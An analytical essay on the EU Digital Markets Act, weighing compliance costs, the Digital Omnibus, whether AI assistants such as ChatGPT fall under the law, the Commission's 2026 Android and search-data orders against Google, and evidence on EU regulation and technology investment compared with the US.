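In its 2020 impact assessment, the Commission forecast that complying with the DMA would cost all gatekeepers together about €21–28 million. Aralu and colleagues compare this with statements company representatives made at DMA workshops in 2025, which they take from an article by the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz, who also writes for ICLE.

| Company | What it said about its own costs |
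|---|---|
| Amazon | "Multiple orders of magnitude" above the forecast |
| Apple | Hundreds of thousands of hours of engineers' time |
| Google | About 3,000 people, mostly engineers, working full-time for two years on Article 5(2) alone |
| Meta | Over 11,000 employees involved and close to 600,000 engineering hours |

The Commission's forecast looks far too low, although the companies have an interest in high figures and none of these statements includes a total in euros. At an assumed €100 an hour, Meta's engineering time alone would cost €60 million, more than twice the forecast for all gatekeepers. Google's figure amounts to 6,000 years of full-time work.

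These figures cover only the DMA, and even a clear rule can be expensive to obey, so they don't show that overlapping laws caused the expense. Aralu and colleagues also cite a 2025 report for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, which estimated the cost of complying with EU digital regulation at $2.2 billion a year and the total cost, including lost revenue, at up to $97.6 billion. Lost revenue is a poor measure of harm to the economy, because when an app developer stops paying Apple a commission, the developer keeps the money.

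### The Digital Omnibus and the Fitness Check

The Commission now accepts part of the criticism. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act, but not the DMA. The promised saving is €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*.

The Parliament adopted the part on AI in June 2026. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly gave the EU more time.

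The data part of the Digital Omnibus is still a proposal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. They want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and make AI training easier, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, objects that data protection would suffer. The Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The institutions still have to negotiate a final text. Even if the GDPR becomes more permissive, Article 5(2) of the DMA will still require gatekeepers to get consent before combining personal data across services. The anti-commons argument is right on this point, because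 relaxing one law doesn't make data available if another law still restricts its use.

Some defenders of regulation also doubt that the package will simplify much. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (Supramundane Agency, 2026), Robin Berjon accepts that EU rules have become too complex but finds that only a few of the data provisions make them simpler. Berjon argues that markets need clear rules and predictable enforcement, and that uncertainty favours established firms that can withstand it. Aralu and colleagues similarly warn that the cost of complying with several laws may entrench the large platforms those laws are meant to restrain.

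The Digital Fitness Check has a wider scope. The Commission opened it in November 2025 to examine the combined effects of the EU's digital laws, and Aralu and colleagues responded to the consultation in March 2026. They want the Commission to study how the laws interact and to revise or repeal rules where the evidence shows harm. The Fitness Check is only an evaluation, so changing the DMA would still require a new Commission proposal and the agreement of the Parliament and the member states.

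## Do EU rules hold back innovation, in AI and compared with the United States?

Colangelo's most recent argument about innovation, in a Truth on the Market post on the DMA and AI, is that competition law is slow but adaptable. He argues that authorities can apply its general standards to a technology nobody foresaw, while detailed rules go out of date when the market changes.

A dispute over WhatsApp supports his point about adaptability. In February 2026 the European Commission told Meta that it might order the company to readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp while an antitrust investigation continued. WhatsApp was already a core platform service under the DMA, but the Commission used competition law. The Commission accepts in its 2026 staff document that the DMA cannot "tackle every competition issue in the AI value chain".

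### Which AI assistants the DMA covers

If someone asks Gemini on an Android phone to find and book a hotel, the DMA already applies, because Google is a gatekeeper, Android is a core platform service, and Google's duties extend to the AI it builds into Android. Those duties don't apply if the person uses ChatGPT instead, because the Commission has not designated OpenAI as a gatekeeper. The Commission could designate OpenAI even before the company became entrenched, if it expected that to happen soon, but ICLE points out that the Commission can designate a firm only for a type of service on the DMA's list.

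Generative AI isn't on that list, but virtual assistants are, so whether the DMA covers a chatbot depends largely on whether it counts as one. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests or questions and, in response, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Since October 2025, ChatGPT has let people use other companies' apps and shop without leaving the chat, which seems to fit the definition, though a chatbot that only answers questions probably doesn't.

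In *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI*, a 2025 report for the think tank CERRE, Bostoen and Jan Krämer propose using this category now and changing the law later to make the position more certain. AI agents can take actions on their own as well as respond to prompts. The journal version found the DMA surprisingly future-proof, according to the University of Passau's *Is the Digital Markets Act Ready for Agentic AI?* Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, is less confident, because agents' business models vary so much that the DMA may not apply to all of them. ICLE counts him among the scholars who want the Commission to open a market investigation under Article 19, the DMA's procedure for studying whether to add new types of service. Adding one would still require new legislation.

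Colangelo is therefore right that the law doesn't clearly cover new AI companies, but the gap may be narrower than his post suggests. OpenAI would also have to meet the DMA's thresholds. ChatGPT's search function alone probably has enough monthly users, but who would count toward the required 10,000 business users is less clear.

The ICLE white paper argues more convincingly that the DMA's duties might not suit an AI company even if the Commission designated it. Many of them target firms that run a marketplace and also sell on it. An AI agent could become powerful without owning any hotels if enough travellers let it choose for them. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, whom ICLE cites, warn that the agents with the most users could learn to make the best recommendations and then charge suppliers heavily for access. The DMA requires only app stores, search engines and social networks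 to offer businesses fair terms of access. If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, that duty wouldn't limit what OpenAI charged hotels.

### Too early or too late

ICLE favors waiting because AI markets may not develop as earlier digital markets did. One person gains little when another starts using ChatGPT, whereas a messaging app is useless until other people join it. Developers can also use smaller datasets and synthetic data, which other software generates, so they depend less on the user data that large platforms hold. ICLE argues that if those platforms could easily extend their power into AI, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have risen as they have. It also cites a 2026 study by Nicolas Padilla and colleagues, who found that people who adopt AI tools may search the web much less, which would threaten Google's main business even without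 regulation.

Regulators also have a poor record of predicting where competition will come from. Sileoni and Stagnaro write that the Commission was pursuing Microsoft while Apple and Google grew, and was watching four large technology firms when a company outside that group brought AI into people's homes.

ICLE fears that fixed duties would discourage developers from trying different functions and designs. The DMA's thresholds limit this risk, since a start-up with two million users would have no new duties. The risk is greater for a company such as OpenAI, which is large enough to qualify but still changing its product. In separate comments to regulators, ICLE opposes making AI a core platform service because "AI" covers products that don't compete with each other, such as software for reading X-rays and models for predicting how proteins fold. That is a good reason not to regulate AI as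 one service, but lawmakers could add a narrower category for assistants that connect users with businesses.

The DMA's reasoning favours acting sooner. If the fear of acting too late justified regulating search engines and app stores, it may also justify regulating AI assistants, and ICLE accepts this. The success of new companies is weaker evidence of open competition than it first appears, because many depend on the gatekeepers for money and computing power. In April 2026, for example, Google was preparing to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic.

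In its first review of the DMA, the Commission concluded that it was "too early for legislative changes", as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports, and left officials to adapt the rules through individual decisions. ICLE says this may postpone the dilemma without resolving it. It would prefer a separate competition policy for AI, but doesn't explain what that policy would contain. Waiting seems reasonable until someone does, especially as the Commission could still try to designate an AI company as a search engine or virtual assistant.

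### The orders on Android and search data

The Commission has gone further with existing gatekeepers, issuing two binding decisions on Google on 16 July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). One requires Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android features as Gemini has. People will be able to call up their chosen assistant by voice and have it act inside other apps, for instance to book a taxi. The other requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including chatbots that search the web, at a price set by a formula.

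In this case regulation is meant to help new companies innovate. Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, argues that every assistant has to reach people through a phone's operating system, and that Google let only Gemini use the features an assistant needs. Because AI improves with use, an early advantage could grow quickly and be hard to reverse. About 60% of EU users have an Android device, so a rival that can't work properly on Android loses much of its potential market. ICLE's claim that network effects are weak also needs qualifying, since an assistant may still improve as its developer learns from more users.

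Critics have raised security and privacy concerns. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), published before the final decisions, argues that sharing search data on this scale conflicts with the GDPR's standards for anonymisation. It also objects that the rules suit today's conversational assistants and include no way to revise access as AI agents begin to act without constant supervision. Colangelo has a similar concern about rules becoming outdated. The final decision on search data partly addresses the privacy objection by requiring several layers of anonymisation, letting Google assess the risks of sharing with a particular company, and allowing the Commission to change the safeguards later.

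The Commission also made its Android measures more flexible. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares the decision with the April draft and finds that twelve of the thirteen planned features remain. To use five of them, rivals must pass a certification process that Google will run. Certification should help keep out unsafe software, but it gives Google some control over which competitors can use those features. Colangelo saw the same difficulty in the Android Auto case.

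Google has challenged both requirements in court. According to Sood's *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (2026), the company says people's search queries could reach its rivals without enough protection. It also warns that the harm would be irreversible (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). If a court later cancelled the order, that would not undo any use rivals had already made of the data.

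The timetable weakens the claim that rules made in advance are fast. Google had to comply with both duties from March 2024. The Commission opened its proceedings in January 2026 and finished them in under six months. But Google doesn't have to start sharing the data until January 2027, and Android users won't see the changes until July 2027. Nobody can yet measure whether the orders have helped innovation.

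### Who has copied the DMA?

Colangelo's chapter in Stagnaro and Năsulea compares the EU with the United States only briefly. He writes that innovation does not, in principle, come from regulation, and that regulation is "often the main brake" on it. He says few countries have followed the DMA, and that the UK and Australia drew on the European experience to design opposite models. He adds that the United States does not seem close to changing its competition rules. The chapter gives no figures on investment or new products in either economy.

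He is right about the United States, where a Senate committee approved a bill with some similar bans in 2022 but the full Senate never voted on it. He overstates the contrast with the UK. A British law of 2024 lets the competition authority designate powerful technology firms and write rules for each one. This is more flexible than the DMA, but it still regulates firms in advance. A Japanese law passed the same year requires Apple and Google to allow rival app stores on smartphones, much as the DMA does.

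The Brussels effect can also work through companies, when a firm finds it easier to follow EU rules everywhere than to run two versions of a product. The DMA has had less influence of this kind. In 2024, for example, Apple opened iPhones to other app stores only in the EU. A law that few other jurisdictions adopt may still work well where it applies, so the lack of imitators is weak evidence of the DMA's effect on innovation.

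At an EPICENTER conference in April 2025, Colangelo said that the number and complexity of EU laws encourage less successful companies to move to countries with easier rules, according to Brussels Signal's *EU 'doesn't know what it's doing with digital laws'*. But the main EU digital laws apply to companies that serve people in the EU, wherever they are based. A German start-up that moved to Texas would still have to follow the GDPR for its German customers, so moving would help mainly if it planned to sell in America first.

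### Did the GDPR reduce investment?

Stagnaro and Năsulea argue that large platforms have responded to EU rules by keeping new services out of Europe. For example, Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States in July 2023 but waited until December to launch it in the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules. This five-month delay doesn't show whether European companies invent less because of regulation.

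The best evidence Colangelo's colleagues at ICLE cite on this question is about the GDPR. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals for young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change in the United States to estimate what would have happened in the EU without the GDPR. They found that the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States.

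For example, if both places had 100 deals a month before the law and the United States still had 100 afterwards, the EU would have had about 74. The relative fall would also be 26% if European deals stayed at 100 and American deals rose to about 135. The method removes influences that affected both places equally, such as a worldwide fall in technology shares, but not those that affected only one of them around the time of the law, such as the large cut in American corporate tax that took effect in January 2018.

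The study also covers a short period, and some investors may have only postponed deals until they understood the new law. The number of deals is only a rough guide to innovation, since many funded companies never produce anything new. On the other hand, the GDPR also applied to American companies with European customers. If it discouraged investment in them too, the comparison would understate the harm.

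The study is good evidence that a broad EU digital law discouraged investment in young companies, at least for a while, but it is much weaker evidence about the DMA. The GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, including the smallest, while the DMA imposes its duties on a handful of very large companies. A start-up has to pay for its own GDPR compliance, but under the DMA it may gain access to Android without paying for it. Stricter data rules could therefore reduce investment while the DMA increased it.

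### Europe's shortage of capital

In the same EPICENTER volume, the economist Cécile Philippe gives another explanation for Europe's weakness in technology. She argues that European companies lack investors willing to take large risks for many years. In much of Europe, current workers' contributions pay for current pensions, so the pension system builds up little money to invest. At the end of 2021, pension fund assets were worth 34% of GDP in the EU, compared with an OECD average of 100%. In Germany, France, Italy and Spain, retirement savings were worth 8–15% of GDP.

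EU stock markets are correspondingly small. At the end of 2022, companies listed on EU exchanges were worth €9.9 trillion, about a quarter of the value of those on the two main American exchanges. Businesses in the EU spent 1.39% of GDP on research and development that year, compared with 2.83% in the United States. Philippe argues that banks can finance better machines for a factory but are poorly suited to financing a company that may lose money for years before it has a product.

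AI makes this shortage more serious because advanced models cost so much to build. In another chapter of the volume, Diana Năsulea and William Hongsong Wang cite a projection that all AI investment in the EU would total about €42 billion in 2025. OpenAI alone raised more than twice as much, $122 billion, in a funding round announced in March 2026. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who spoke at the same conference as Colangelo, also criticised the EU's digital laws. But Brussels Signal quotes her as saying that European companies "call the US" when they need money.

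The timing supports Philippe's explanation. In 2002 the EU set a target of spending 3% of GDP on research, and it has never reached it. The car industry still dominates European research spending, as it did in 2003, while technology companies have taken the lead in America. The GDPR took effect in 2018 and the DMA's duties in 2024, so neither can have caused a gap that was already growing.

A lack of capital doesn't fully explain the gap. America's stock market is large partly because its technology companies succeeded, so some of the difference in capital may be a result of innovation rather than a cause. A long-standing shortage of savings also can't explain a sudden fall in deals in 2018. The lack of capital helps explain the size of the gap, but the GDPR may also have widened it. Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands have the same EU digital rules as Germany and Italy but very large pension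 funds. If they produce more technology companies for their size, that would favour Philippe's explanation, though the two groups differ in many other ways.

Philippe also blames regulation for part of the shortage, but she means rules on pensions, banks and insurers, which repealing the DMA would not change.

### The American case against Google Search

The United States has dealt with Google's power in search by enforcing antitrust law after the fact, as Colangelo would prefer. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, arguing that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine. These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in *United States v. Google* in August 2024 and announced his remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the case began.

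The judge banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share part of its search index and some user data with qualified competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement if the deals weren't exclusive. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked him to suspend the data sharing in the meantime.

The case is a good example of the adaptability that Colangelo values. ChatGPT didn't exist when the Justice Department sued, but the judge extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini. He also considered the new competition from AI companies when he decided how far the remedies should go. The EU would have to amend the DMA to add a new type of service.

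The American court also acted faster than the Commission. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and the court decided on remedies in September 2025. The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020 but did not specify how Google must share its search data until July 2026.

But the American case took five years to deal with one company's search business, and Google kept its exclusive contracts for most of that time. The DMA also covers app stores, messaging, browsers and online marketplaces, while American authorities have to bring a separate case for each. Now that the DMA is in force, the Commission can specify a new duty in about six months, as it did for Android, without first proving that Google broke the law.
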